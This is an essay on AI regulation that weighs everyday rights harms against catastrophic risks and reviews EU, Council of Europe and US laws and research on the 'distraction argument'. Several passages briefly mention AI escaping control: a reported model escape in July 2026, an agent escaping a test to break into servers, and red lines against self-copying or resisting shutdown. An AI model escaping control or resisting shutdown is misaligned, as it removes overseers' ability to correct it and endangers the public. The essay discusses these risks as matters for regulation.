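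In 2014 Alex Voorhoeve proposed adding up some smaller claims and ignoring others. A claim counts against a death only if the person making it could reasonably put it ahead of saving a stranger's life. Nobody may let a stranger drown to keep software from checking their messages, so the billion light intrusions don't count. Someone might well be entitled to refuse to spend a year in prison to save a stranger, so wrongful imprisonment counts, and enough cases of it could outweigh a death.

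Of these views, Voorhoeve's is the most useful for assessing the scanning law. On that view, legislators should worry less about how many conversations the software checks and more about how many people suffer badly after a flag. The boundary for suffering badly is vague, though, and a researcher who loses her job during a police investigation could fall on either side.

### Judging a risk before or after the outcome

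In reality nobody knows whether scanning would save a life, and it matters whether people judge the law by the chances beforehand or by who ends up hurt. Johann Frick (2015) illustrates the difference with a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. The other would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of perfect health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

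The second vaccine may be better for every child when judged beforehand. But afterwards about 1,000 children are dead, and each has a stronger complaint than any child with a limp would have had. Frick defends judging the choice beforehand. Marc Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve had argued in 2013 that we should decide as we would with full information, which favours the children who would die.

The model in the earlier example has a yearly chance between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 1,000 of contributing to ten million deaths. In a world of about 8 billion people, that puts each person's own yearly risk between 1 in 800 million and 1 in 800,000. An American's yearly risk of dying in a road crash is roughly 1 in 8,000. Before any catastrophe, a reasonable person could decide that her privacy is worth more than the part of this small risk that scanning would remove. She would have less reason to refuse scanning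 at the upper end of the range, especially if only software reads her messages.

After an attack, its ten million victims would have a stronger complaint than any scanned user. This supports scanning less than it seems to, because the attack will probably never happen, whereas in Frick's example some children are almost certain to die. Someone who imagines looking back on the decision to scan must also imagine the more likely future, in which there was no plot and the scanner sent thousands of innocent people's conversations to reviewers.

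Most of the difference between the two approaches disappears when the catastrophe is extinction. Extinction would kill everyone, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of it is a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for every person alive, which is not a trivial risk. Individual rights may therefore account for the danger of extinction to living people better than they account for the danger of a smaller catastrophe.

### People who may never be born

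Many people think extinction would be bad for reasons beyond the deaths of everyone alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war ends human history. Counting violations of the right to life reverses this ranking, because in a population of 8 billion the first war kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills only 80 million more.

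Longtermists hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. The philosopher William MacAskill estimates that 80 trillion people would be yet to be born if humanity lasted as long as a typical mammal species, about a million years. Lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would then be worth 80 million lives on average. Compared with that figure, the privacy of everyone alive looks small. Access Now calls this kind of reasoning radically utilitarian. MacAskill himself warns against violating rights for the sake of such calculations.

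A rights-based framework can protect some future people. If someone buries a bomb with a 100-year timer, they wrong the people it kills, even though none of those people was alive at the time. A child born in 2060 could similarly have a complaint against people who released an engineered virus in 2030. But if humanity dies out in 2030, that child never exists, so there is no child whose rights were violated.

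The Maastricht Principles on the Human Rights of Future Generations, which a group of legal experts adopted in 2023, reflect this view. They are not binding, but are meant to set out what human rights law already implies. They define future generations as those that do not exist yet but will, and they recognise no right to be born. Under these principles, a permanent tyranny would violate the rights of everyone born into it. Extinction would violate the rights of the people it killed, but not those of the people it prevented from being born.

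A longtermist can count 80 trillion possible lives as a reason for the scanning law. Under the Maastricht Principles, however, future people's rights count both for and against the law, because future people have the same rights as everyone else, including privacy, and a surveillance system built to protect them may be in use when they are born.

Lawyers could try to fill the gap in other ways. Bajgar and Horenovsky leave room to add the rights of future generations to their list if a consensus develops. Bublitz and Winter don't rely on such rights and would have judges consider humanity's future as an interest that belongs to neither party in the case. This approach can cover people who would otherwise never exist, but it can't override anyone's established rights.

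A government defending a scanning law would be wise to rely only on the 8 billion people already alive, because its case is much weaker if it relies on people who may never exist. Alexy's 2014 article divides reliability into an empirical part and a normative part and multiplies them. If the risk of extinction is merely not evidently false, and so is the moral claim that courts should count people who may never exist, each part is 1/4 and reliability is 1/16. A serious threat, which starts at 4, then counts as 1/4. Even a light privacy loss, which counts as 1, outweighs it four to one.

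### The case for and against absolute limits

Ponomarenko (2023) points out that Alexy's formula places no deontological constraint, a rule that holds whatever the consequences, on its inputs. If the number of lives in danger counts and is high enough, the formula could in principle justify torturing a suspect's child to find a hidden pathogen.

Mattias Kumm and Alec Walen take up this worry in *Human Dignity and Proportionality*. Many liberals think of rights as "trumps" over policy, and a right that has to survive a balancing test does not seem to be a trump. Ponomarenko writes that Kumm and Walen think dignity can give someone a "nearly absolute right" not to be used as an instrument for others when a measure would sacrifice that person's life or physical integrity. Alexy thinks balancing itself produces firm limits, because hardly any reason is strong enough to justify the gravest attacks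 on dignity. His argument is less reassuring when a billion lives are at stake, because saving them may be a strong enough reason.

Courts have sometimes refused to weigh a person's rights against the lives that violating them might save. In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner with innocent passengers on board. In *Gäfgen v. Germany* (2010), police had threatened a kidnapper with severe pain because they believed the 11-year-old boy he had taken was still alive. The European Court of Human Rights held that the aim of saving the child could not justify the threat.

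The best argument for absolute limits in the case of AI is that officials can be wrong about whether there is an emergency. Those who torture or imprison people without trial usually believe they face one. When the feared catastrophe has never happened and the evidence is secret, no one can easily show them they are wrong. A fixed rule protects people from mistaken emergencies, which may be far more common than real ones. Campaigns for red lines apply the same thinking to what developers may build.

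The argument against absolute limits is that a real emergency could still happen. If torturing one person would certainly save a billion others, a government that refused would seem to care more about its own innocence than about their lives. Nozick himself left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Some philosophers accept that the limit no longer applies above a certain number of deaths, but they struggle to explain why that number should be a million rather than half a million.

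Uncertainty makes absolute rules harder to state, as Frank Jackson and Michael Smith argued in 2006. Suppose a provider must never help a government torture someone. Every report to a foreign police force carries some chance of doing so, so a rule that forbids any chance would mean the provider could never report a plot to police abroad. If the rule instead allows a 1 percent chance per report, a hundred independent reports at that level of risk are more likely than not to lead to at least one case of torture. European human rights law sets a threshold of this kind within an absolute rule, forbidding states to send anyone to a country where they face a "real risk" of torture.

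Privacy is a qualified right, but part of it may deserve absolute protection. In a 2004 judgment on bugging homes, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that the police must stop listening when a conversation enters the core of private life, such as intimate talk between family members. Conversations about crimes fall outside that core. Some people now confide in a chatbot as they would in a diary, and a scanner has to check a message to determine whether it is intimate or criminal.

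An absolute rule against software looking at users' material would therefore end all scanning. An absolute rule could instead forbid people to store, read or share intimate material that the software has found harmless, and forbid providers to report users to governments likely to torture them. These two limits would reduce protection against an engineered epidemic very little. A ban on all scanning would reduce it more, and its defenders would have to justify the ban to people who never used the model and could die because someone else did.

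## Writing both kinds of harm into law

Legislators who want to prevent both everyday and catastrophic harms have at least four models. The European Union has one law with separate duties for each kind of harm. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 member states, has written a general treaty. American states are passing separate laws on discrimination and on frontier models. The UN human rights office argues that states already have a continuing duty of due diligence, whatever new laws they pass.

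| | Who must act | Main gaps | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Companies and public bodies that supply or use AI in the EU | Military and national security uses | Bans and large-model duties apply; most rules on high-risk uses wait until December 2027 |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify it | Defence and national security; each state chooses how to deal with companies | Not in force |
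| US state laws | Employers in some states; developers of frontier models | Harms that fall between the two kinds of law | Frontier law in force in California; New York and Illinois follow on 1 January 2027 |
| Due diligence | Every state | No means of enforcement | A UN report that binds nobody |

### The EU's two tracks

The AI Act deals with everyday harms mainly by regulating particular uses of AI, and with catastrophic harms by regulating the most capable models. High-risk uses include hiring, education, policing, credit and welfare benefits. Suppliers of systems for these uses must manage the risks and check their data for bias.

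Some organisations that use such a system must also assess its impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a welfare office would have to describe:

- how it will use the system, how often and for how long;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and which specific harms they risk;
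- how staff will oversee the system;
- what the office will do if the harm happens, including how people can complain.

The last item is valuable because it covers what happens to people after the software flags them, when most of the damage occurred in the Dutch childcare scandal. The office sends the results to a national regulator but doesn't need its approval. If the regulator later finds a risk to people's rights, it can order changes, even to a system that complies with the Act.

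This duty covers public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. If a hiring tool wrongly rejected a million applicants, its supplier would have had to check it for bias, but a supermarket that bought it would not have had to assess how it might affect its own applicants.

The Act also bans some uses of AI, including certain kinds of social scoring, building facial recognition databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use live facial recognition to identify people in public, except for purposes such as searching for an abducted person or preventing a terrorist attack. A judge or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. Whoever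 decides must consider the seriousness, probability and scale of both the harm that the police fear and the effects on the rights of everyone concerned, so they may have to weigh a feared attack against the privacy of a crowd.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and attack. The European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can ask the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the criteria for this category, but they do not need permission to release it.

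The Act does not cover research and testing before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. Yet it requires developers of the largest models to assess risks that may come from developing them. Lawyers could therefore disagree about how far the Act applies to an escape like the one at OpenAI in July 2026, if the model involved had not yet been released.

### How the code of practice ranks the risks

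The Act's definition of systemic risk places fundamental rights alongside public health and safety. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 to help developers comply, does not give them equal weight. It requires every company that signs its safety chapter to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

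In a second stage, the company searches five broad categories, including fundamental rights, for any further systemic risks. The code mentions discrimination and privacy as examples to consider. The company must assess and reduce one of these risks only if it first decides that the risk is systemic.

Suppose a developer finds that its new model writes weaker job references for women than for men, which could affect millions of people. But a systemic risk has to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and older models wrote biased references too. The developer could reasonably conclude that the bias is not a systemic risk and take it no further under the code. It could not set aside the risk of biological weapons in this way, even if its tests suggested that the danger was small.

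There is a good argument for this ranking. A model's ability to help make a pathogen is dangerous whoever deploys it, while whether biased output hurts anyone depends on who uses it and for what, which the Act's rules on high-risk uses address. But the argument depends on those rules being in force, and most of them are not.

The code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it in 2025, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show the Commission how.

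The penalties are higher for everyday harms. Breaking one of the bans can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, according to The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). The maximum for breaching the large-model duties is €15 million or 3 percent.

### What the 2026 amendments delayed

The rules on high-risk uses such as hiring, education and policing were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026). Industry and member states had complained that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. The amendments also postponed rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

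Duties on large models had applied since August 2025, and the amendments did not change them. The AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The EU could then start enforcing its rules on catastrophic risk, but most of its rules on everyday harm, which had been due to apply from the same day, did not take effect.

Some systems may stay exempt for much longer. Cooley explains that if a type of high-risk system was on the market before the deadline, suppliers can keep selling it without new obligations until they significantly change its design. The firm gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The original Act set that date for public systems already in use, so a welfare office with an old screening program could have almost four more years to comply.

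The amendments also strengthened some protections against everyday harm. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. Another new article lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This sensibly balances privacy and equality, because nobody can check whether a tool rejects more applicants from one ethnic group without knowing the applicants' ethnicity.

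### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, requires states to make AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. States must assess risks, prevent discrimination, protect privacy and give people a way to challenge decisions that significantly affect their rights. Because the convention covers human rights in general, it includes the right to life and could also apply to catastrophic harms.

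The convention applies fully to public authorities, but SecurityWeek points out that its wording on private companies is looser. States must "address risks and impacts" from companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose, either by applying its rules to companies directly or by taking other measures. According to the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, Norway has chosen to apply the rules, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, which campaigns for rights-based AI policy, said she was disappointed that the text did not fully cover private companies' systems, which have the greatest impact.

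The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also exempts research until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. The exception for testing may matter for catastrophic harm, because an AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into a company's servers could easily interfere with the privacy of people whose data is stored there.

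A clause in Article 16 requires each state to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or some other measure for uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The state decides which uses are incompatible, and the clause requires only the assessment. A government that considered a ban on predictive policing and rejected it would have complied.

The convention does not bind any state yet. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, and takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but not China. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, has ratified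 the convention, on 15 May 2026. Even if four more ratifications arrived in December 2026, it could not take effect before April 2027.

Once in force, the convention will have no court or committee of its own to hear individual complaints. People will depend on remedies in their own country, and a conference of its member states will review how well the treaty is working.

### Separate laws in American states

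American states mostly address the two kinds of harm in separate laws. Their laws on AI discrimination differ widely. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, and has required them to tell people when they use AI in decisions such as hiring. Texas forbids using AI with intent to discriminate, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. An applicant with statistics like those sought in the Workday case could therefore have a claim under the Illinois law but would probably fail under the Texas one. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year and to publish the results.

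The frontier laws cover different companies and regulate them differently. California requires developers of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and to report on each new model before release. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York requires incident reports within 72 hours. California's law also protects employees who report concerns, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

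One clear advantage of California's law over the EU's is that it expressly covers catastrophic risk from models that a company uses only internally. Large developers have to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of that risk. This coverage matters because a model could escape human control before anyone sells it.

The American frontier laws do not require developers to keep risk below any particular level. As first passed, New York's act barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments that aligned the act with California's removed that ban. A developer can now comply by publishing a plan that allows a good deal of risk and following it.

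Separate laws for everyday and catastrophic harms let legislators write rules suited to each without waiting for agreement on the other. However, some harms, such as those from a chatbot that encourages despair, fit neither kind of law. States that notice such cases have to write further laws for them.

Opponents can also attack one law and leave the other in place. Colorado passed a broad law against AI discrimination in 2024 but postponed it the following year. In December 2025 President Trump criticised Colorado's law by name in an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws.

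### A duty that states may already have

In its report of 18 June 2026, the UN human rights office argues instead that states already have a duty of due diligence over AI, and sets out what that duty requires. According to García Salamanca's *State Obligations in the Digital Age*, the report draws on older cases about harm across borders, including the dispute over mines in Albanian waters, and on a 2025 opinion on climate change from the Inter-American Court. It adopts a stricter standard from that opinion, under which a state must look ahead, use the best available science, monitor independently and give people access to a remedy.

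García Salamanca points out that most reports to the UN Human Rights Council on digital technologies had treated due diligence mainly as a task for companies, although international law had long applied the standard to states. A state's duty covers both its own use of AI and its regulation of companies, from data brokers to developers. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the report recommends that states assess effects on human rights throughout a system's life, order independent audits and monitor how systems perform in practice. It also recommends that they publish registers of the AI that public bodies use and let people contest decisions and ask for a human review.

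A state's duty begins when the state knows or ought to know of a danger. García Salamanca notes that scientists have documented biased outcomes and automated errors, so governments cannot claim not to know about them. As with the right to life, this reasoning works better for biological misuse than for extinction.

The report also invokes the precautionary principle. If a state cannot assess or reduce the risks of an AI system in a sensitive area, it may have to refrain from using it. García Salamanca thinks this effectively makes states prove that a system is safe before they use it. That reading goes beyond what most international courts have accepted, but it is easier to defend for a government's own systems than for private products. A welfare office, for example, can keep using caseworkers until it has evidence that the new software works.

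The report singles out policing, borders, migration, welfare and the military, which all concern what governments do with AI. Summaries of the report mention AI agents and harms that accumulate, but its main recommendations don't include a limit on the capabilities of frontier models. A state could follow most of its advice on welfare software and still have no rules for a company training a dangerous model.

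Many governments require rights assessments in general terms but have no binding standards for buying AI from private companies. The report recommends that contracts guarantee transparency, monitoring and remedies. If the Dutch authorities had bought SyRI from a contractor on these terms, they could not have used the contractor's trade secrets to justify withholding the model from a court.

The report is weak on enforcement. It is not binding, and it ends by inviting governments to seek the office's advice. García Salamanca observes that it proposes no way to enforce these duties against states that lack the will or expertise to carry them out.

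### Why the two kinds of harm need different enforcement

Someone who loses a benefit payment can complain, get the decision changed and receive compensation. If enough people succeed, the benefits office also has a reason to fix its software. In 1984, the economist Steven Shavell explained when such after-the-fact liability prevents harm and when regulation in advance works better. Liability works well if the person responsible knows much more about the risk than a regulator does, but poorly if that person could not pay for the whole harm or would probably never face a lawsuit.

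The first problem is decisive for catastrophes. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in assets, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to ten million deaths. If preventing a death is worth $13 million, the harm would amount to $130 trillion, and the expected harm to $13 billion a year. But the developer cannot lose more than its $100 billion, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year. The threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to spend more than that on prevention, although spending over a thousand times as much could be worthwhile for society.

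In 2024, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a limited accident that could have been a disaster. The extra amount would reflect the greater harm that the developer had risked. This could help where minor accidents come first, but it would not help with a catastrophe that arrives without warning.

Shavell's point about knowledge favours liability, because developers understand their models better than regulators do. Legislators can partly solve this by making developers share what they know. They have three main ways to act before a catastrophe:

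- **Licensing** forbids a company to train or release a model until a regulator approves it. Medicines and passenger aircraft work this way. The regulator needs experts and a standard for what is safe enough, and delay can keep useful products from people.
- **Verification** requires an outsider to check the company's claims. An inspector might repeat its tests for biological misuse or examine the security of its servers.
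- **Limits** forbid a dangerous use or capability altogether, or set a level of risk that no company may exceed.

None of the EU and American laws discussed here requires a licence for a frontier model. The AI Act provides for some verification, while California mostly relies on what developers publish. In its judgment on the Istanbul rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights expected states to license and supervise dangerous activities. If courts applied that judgment to AI, Europe's current law might not meet its standard.

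Everyday harms also need some prevention, because many victims never learn what happened to them. The AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make a decision about them. Anyone may complain to a national regulator about a breach of the Act, and anyone seriously affected by a decision can demand an explanation of the AI system's role. The Act does not itself provide compensation. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to take effect in national law by 9 December 2026, covers software that kills or injures people. It does not cover discrimination alone, so victims of discrimination must use equality or data protection law.

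People worried about a dangerous model have fewer options. Only the Commission enforces the Act's duties on large models. Companies that build products on a model have a formal right to complain to the AI Office about its developer, and a panel of scientists can send the office an alert. Members of the public can write to the Commission, but the Act gives them no comparable right. Rights groups could usefully ask for one, since almost everyone has an interest in whether these models are safe, but few people have a contract with a developer.

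### Kaminski's criticism of risk regulation

The American legal scholar Margot Kaminski argued in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that legislators who treat AI's harms as risks also import the weaknesses of risk regulation. Such regulation tends to look at harm across a whole population and to favour measurable harms, so it can easily overlook an insult to someone's dignity. Regulators usually assume that people will adopt the technology and try only to reduce its side effects. Risk regulation also relies heavily on companies to assess themselves, and often gives the people they harm no legal claim of their own.

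The benefit system from the earlier example scores 200,000 people and wrongly flags 5 percent of them, or 10,000. A risk manager who reduces the error rate to 4 percent prevents 2,000 mistakes, which is a real achievement, but the other 8,000 people still lose their payments. From a human rights perspective, each of them still has a complaint, even though the error rate has fallen.

Supporters of risk regulation can reply that individual rights fail many people too. The two writers who sued over SyRI lost because they could not show that the system had processed their data. An inspector who examined the system in advance would have protected them without such proof. Kaminski herself argued in *Binary Governance* (2019) that individual rights and oversight of whole systems support each other. Complaints reveal faults that inspectors missed, and inspections uncover evidence that people need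 to complain.

The reply justifies having both, but the AI Act provides only weak protection for individuals. The explanation it entitles them to does not oblige a welfare office to change its decision. The EU's data protection law goes further for fully automated decisions, since people can usually demand a human review.

Kaminski's concern about individual claims matters less for catastrophic harms, because compensation could not help the dead, but her point about assuming a technology will be adopted matters more. California's law requires a developer to explain how it will manage the risk of its next model, but does not require a regulator to decide whether anyone should build that model.

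### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Campaigners for red lines want governments to answer that question in advance. In September 2025, during the UN General Assembly, they issued the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asking governments to agree by the end of 2026 on binding international limits and an independent body to enforce them. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, including 10 Nobel laureates. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that no such agreement existed, and governments had still not reached one by early December.

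The organisers left the final list of limits to governments but suggested examples of two kinds. Some concern uses:

- giving an AI system authority to launch nuclear weapons;
- mass surveillance and social scoring;
- passing off an AI system as a human being.

Others concern what a system can do:

- copy or significantly improve itself without human permission;
- help people make weapons of mass destruction;
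- keep running when its operators try to switch it off.

The Next Web points out that the EU's existing bans all concern how people use AI, and that none limits what a system can do. In September, Türk demanded limits on capabilities. Such limits matter because a ban on a use works only if people obey it. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention already forbids states to make biological weapons, but this will not deter someone who has decided to commit mass murder. A limit on capabilities would stop that person from getting an AI system that could help.

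Such a limit is harder to write. The knowledge that helps a scientist design a vaccine may also help an attacker design a pathogen, so banning the capability could cause deaths too. Developers may also not know what a model can do until they have trained it, and users sometimes find abilities that the developer's tests missed.

The EU's new ban on sexual images may offer a way around this. It covers systems intended to make such images. It also covers a general image generator if making them is a foreseeable and repeatable result that needs no significant technical changes, and the supplier lacks adequate safeguards. A supplier may therefore sell a model that is able to make these images as long as its safeguards reliably prevent people from doing so. Legislators could write a similar rule for help with biological weapons.

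The standard would have to be much stricter for catastrophic harms, though. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of abusive images protects many people, but one that stops 99 percent of attempts to design a pathogen could still let through the attempt that causes an epidemic. Regulators would also have to check the safeguards before release, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

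## Checking whether attention to one harm reduces attention to the other

A framework that covers both kinds of harm can still fail if the people who apply it neglect one of them. Access Now and other campaigners say that talk of extinction leads people to neglect everyday harms, a claim that philosophers call the distraction argument. Any regulator, funder or legislature that adopts a single framework needs to know whether the claim is true, and how to notice if this starts to happen in its own work.

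### What the distraction argument claims

The argument is that talk of existential risk causes people to give everyday harms less attention than they otherwise would. A trend in coverage cannot show whether this is true. Suppose newspapers ran 100 articles on biased software in 2022 and 150 in 2025. If they would have run 200 in 2025 without the talk of extinction, that talk reduced attention to biased software even though coverage grew.

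"Attention" can mean at least four things:

- **Public concern:** people worry less about discrimination or privacy after hearing about extinction.
- **Research effort:** scientists who would have studied everyday harms study catastrophic ones.
- **Funding:** donors and governments move money from one to the other.
- **Legislation:** politicians spend time on frontier models that they would have spent on hiring or welfare software.

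Evidence about one kind of attention tells us little about the others. For example, a person can become more worried about both harms at once, but a foundation that spends money on one has less left for the other. Attention to everyday harms could also reduce attention to catastrophic ones.

Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument as it commonly appears in the press. In that version, talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms because it attracts hype and investment to AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about systems that do not exist yet. For each supposed effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it had happened, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

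Swoboda and colleagues found weaknesses throughout the argument that attention to existential risk distracts from everyday harms, and judged it "largely unsupported". Investment in generative AI had grown almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that growth better than warnings of extinction do. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues do accept that some trade-offs exist. For example, a developer who removes biased material from training data may do nothing to reduce existential risk.

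One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so he is not a neutral judge. Some of their evidence is also out of date. They pointed out that California's governor had signed laws on deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk, but he signed one, Senate Bill 53, the next year. They also cited steady or growing interest in AI ethics, but this does not show how much interest there would have been without the attention to catastrophic risk. The people who allege distraction have not shown this either.

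### Three experiments on public concern

An experiment with a control group can show what people think without warnings about existential risk. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 9,300 in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

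Some participants read five headlines about existential risks from AI, others read five about its immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Each headline came with a short introductory text. The headlines came from real articles, and ChatGPT rewrote them in the style of *The New York Times* so that their tone would not differ between groups. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome. The later experiments also asked how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

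The table shows how much the existential headlines changed the average rating.

| Rating | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42 | +0.11 |

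Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only the two changes in the top row and the rise of 0.18 remained statistically significant. The warnings therefore made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about immediate harm. In every group, people considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to cause it.

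Only the drop of 0.42 points fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, and it did not recur in the June experiment with 4,800 Americans. By a rough calculation from the published figures, a drop of about 0.2 points could have gone undetected in the June experiment, but probably not one of 0.42. However, half the participants in the experiment that found the drop were British, and the June experiment included no British participants, so there may still be an effect in Britain.

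These results count against a simple version of the argument, in which a frightening headline makes people forget about bias. They cannot show the effect of years of such headlines, because participants saw five of them once and answered immediately. Participants also didn't have to choose between the harms, since they could rate both a 9. A harder test would ask people to divide $100 between a group that fights discrimination and one that works on catastrophic risk. The participants also weren't selected for being editors, grant officers or legislators, whose choices matter most here. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

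### A test of campaign messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) made people choose between messages about AI harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages each time. The aim was to find out which messages would get people to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

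Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk ranked last overall. They ranked last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues think AI could cause human extinction and want the public to demand rules that would prevent it. They recommend campaigning on jobs and children because the resulting laws on pre-release testing, outside audits and liability could also reduce catastrophic risk. The result is more believable because they had no obvious wish to see warnings of extinction fail, but it does support the strategy they recommend.

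Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. A single message about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have been about zero. Better-written warnings of extinction might have ranked higher. Picking a message in a survey is also much easier than going to a protest.

If the ranking is roughly right, warnings of extinction are unlikely to draw many people away from campaigning about jobs or children. It seems more plausible that a campaign about children could win quick rules on chatbots but leave catastrophic risk unchanged. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that their strategy could get no further than measures such as age restrictions.

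Both kinds of harm also compete for attention with people's other worries. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, which Trippenbach and colleagues cite, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change or unemployment.

### Two maps of the research

Studies of research effort mostly measure the distance between AI safety researchers, who tend to study control and catastrophe, and AI ethics researchers, who tend to study fairness and present harms. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 102,329 papers at 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Of the selected papers, 44.6 percent used only safety keywords, 45.9 percent only ethics keywords and 9.5 percent both.

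Roytburg and Miller then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and report that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field. They also traced chains of co-authors, in which one person has written with a second, who has written with a third. Within five links, 16.9 percent of safety and ethics researchers were connected to each other, compared with 21.5 percent when they assigned the labels at random.

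The divide is real, but the 83.1 percent figure makes it look starker than it is. Roytburg and Miller found that 51 percent of those authors had used keywords from both lists. They also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1 percent of authors lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest routes between the fields. But with random labels the figure was still 52.9 percent, so most of that dependence comes from a pattern found across science, where a few people write papers with many others.

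Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, collected 3,555 papers to study what they argue, about half from the two main conferences on AI ethics and half from collections of safety research. (Kasirzadeh also developed the theory of accumulative risk.) A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the 3,536 papers available in full and scored how far each engaged with the other field's positions and how far it combined the concerns of both.

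| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Little engagement and little combination | 3,373 (95.4%) |
| Combines topics without discussing the other field's positions | 72 |
| Engages with the other field and combines the two | 59 |
| Engages mainly to reject the other field's framing | 32 |

The researchers checked 272 of the scores themselves. Their agreement with the model was only moderate at first. It became substantial after they read the model's explanations and revised some of their own judgements, so the check was not fully independent. Outright rejection was rare, but ethics papers were about four times as likely as safety papers to contain it.

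The fields nevertheless work on many of the same problems. Researchers in both want to understand how a model reaches its outputs, know where its training data came from, prevent its misuse, and keep it reliable when conditions change. They also doubt that current tests measure what they are meant to measure. An invalid test will mislead both an auditor looking for bias and an evaluator looking for weapons knowledge.

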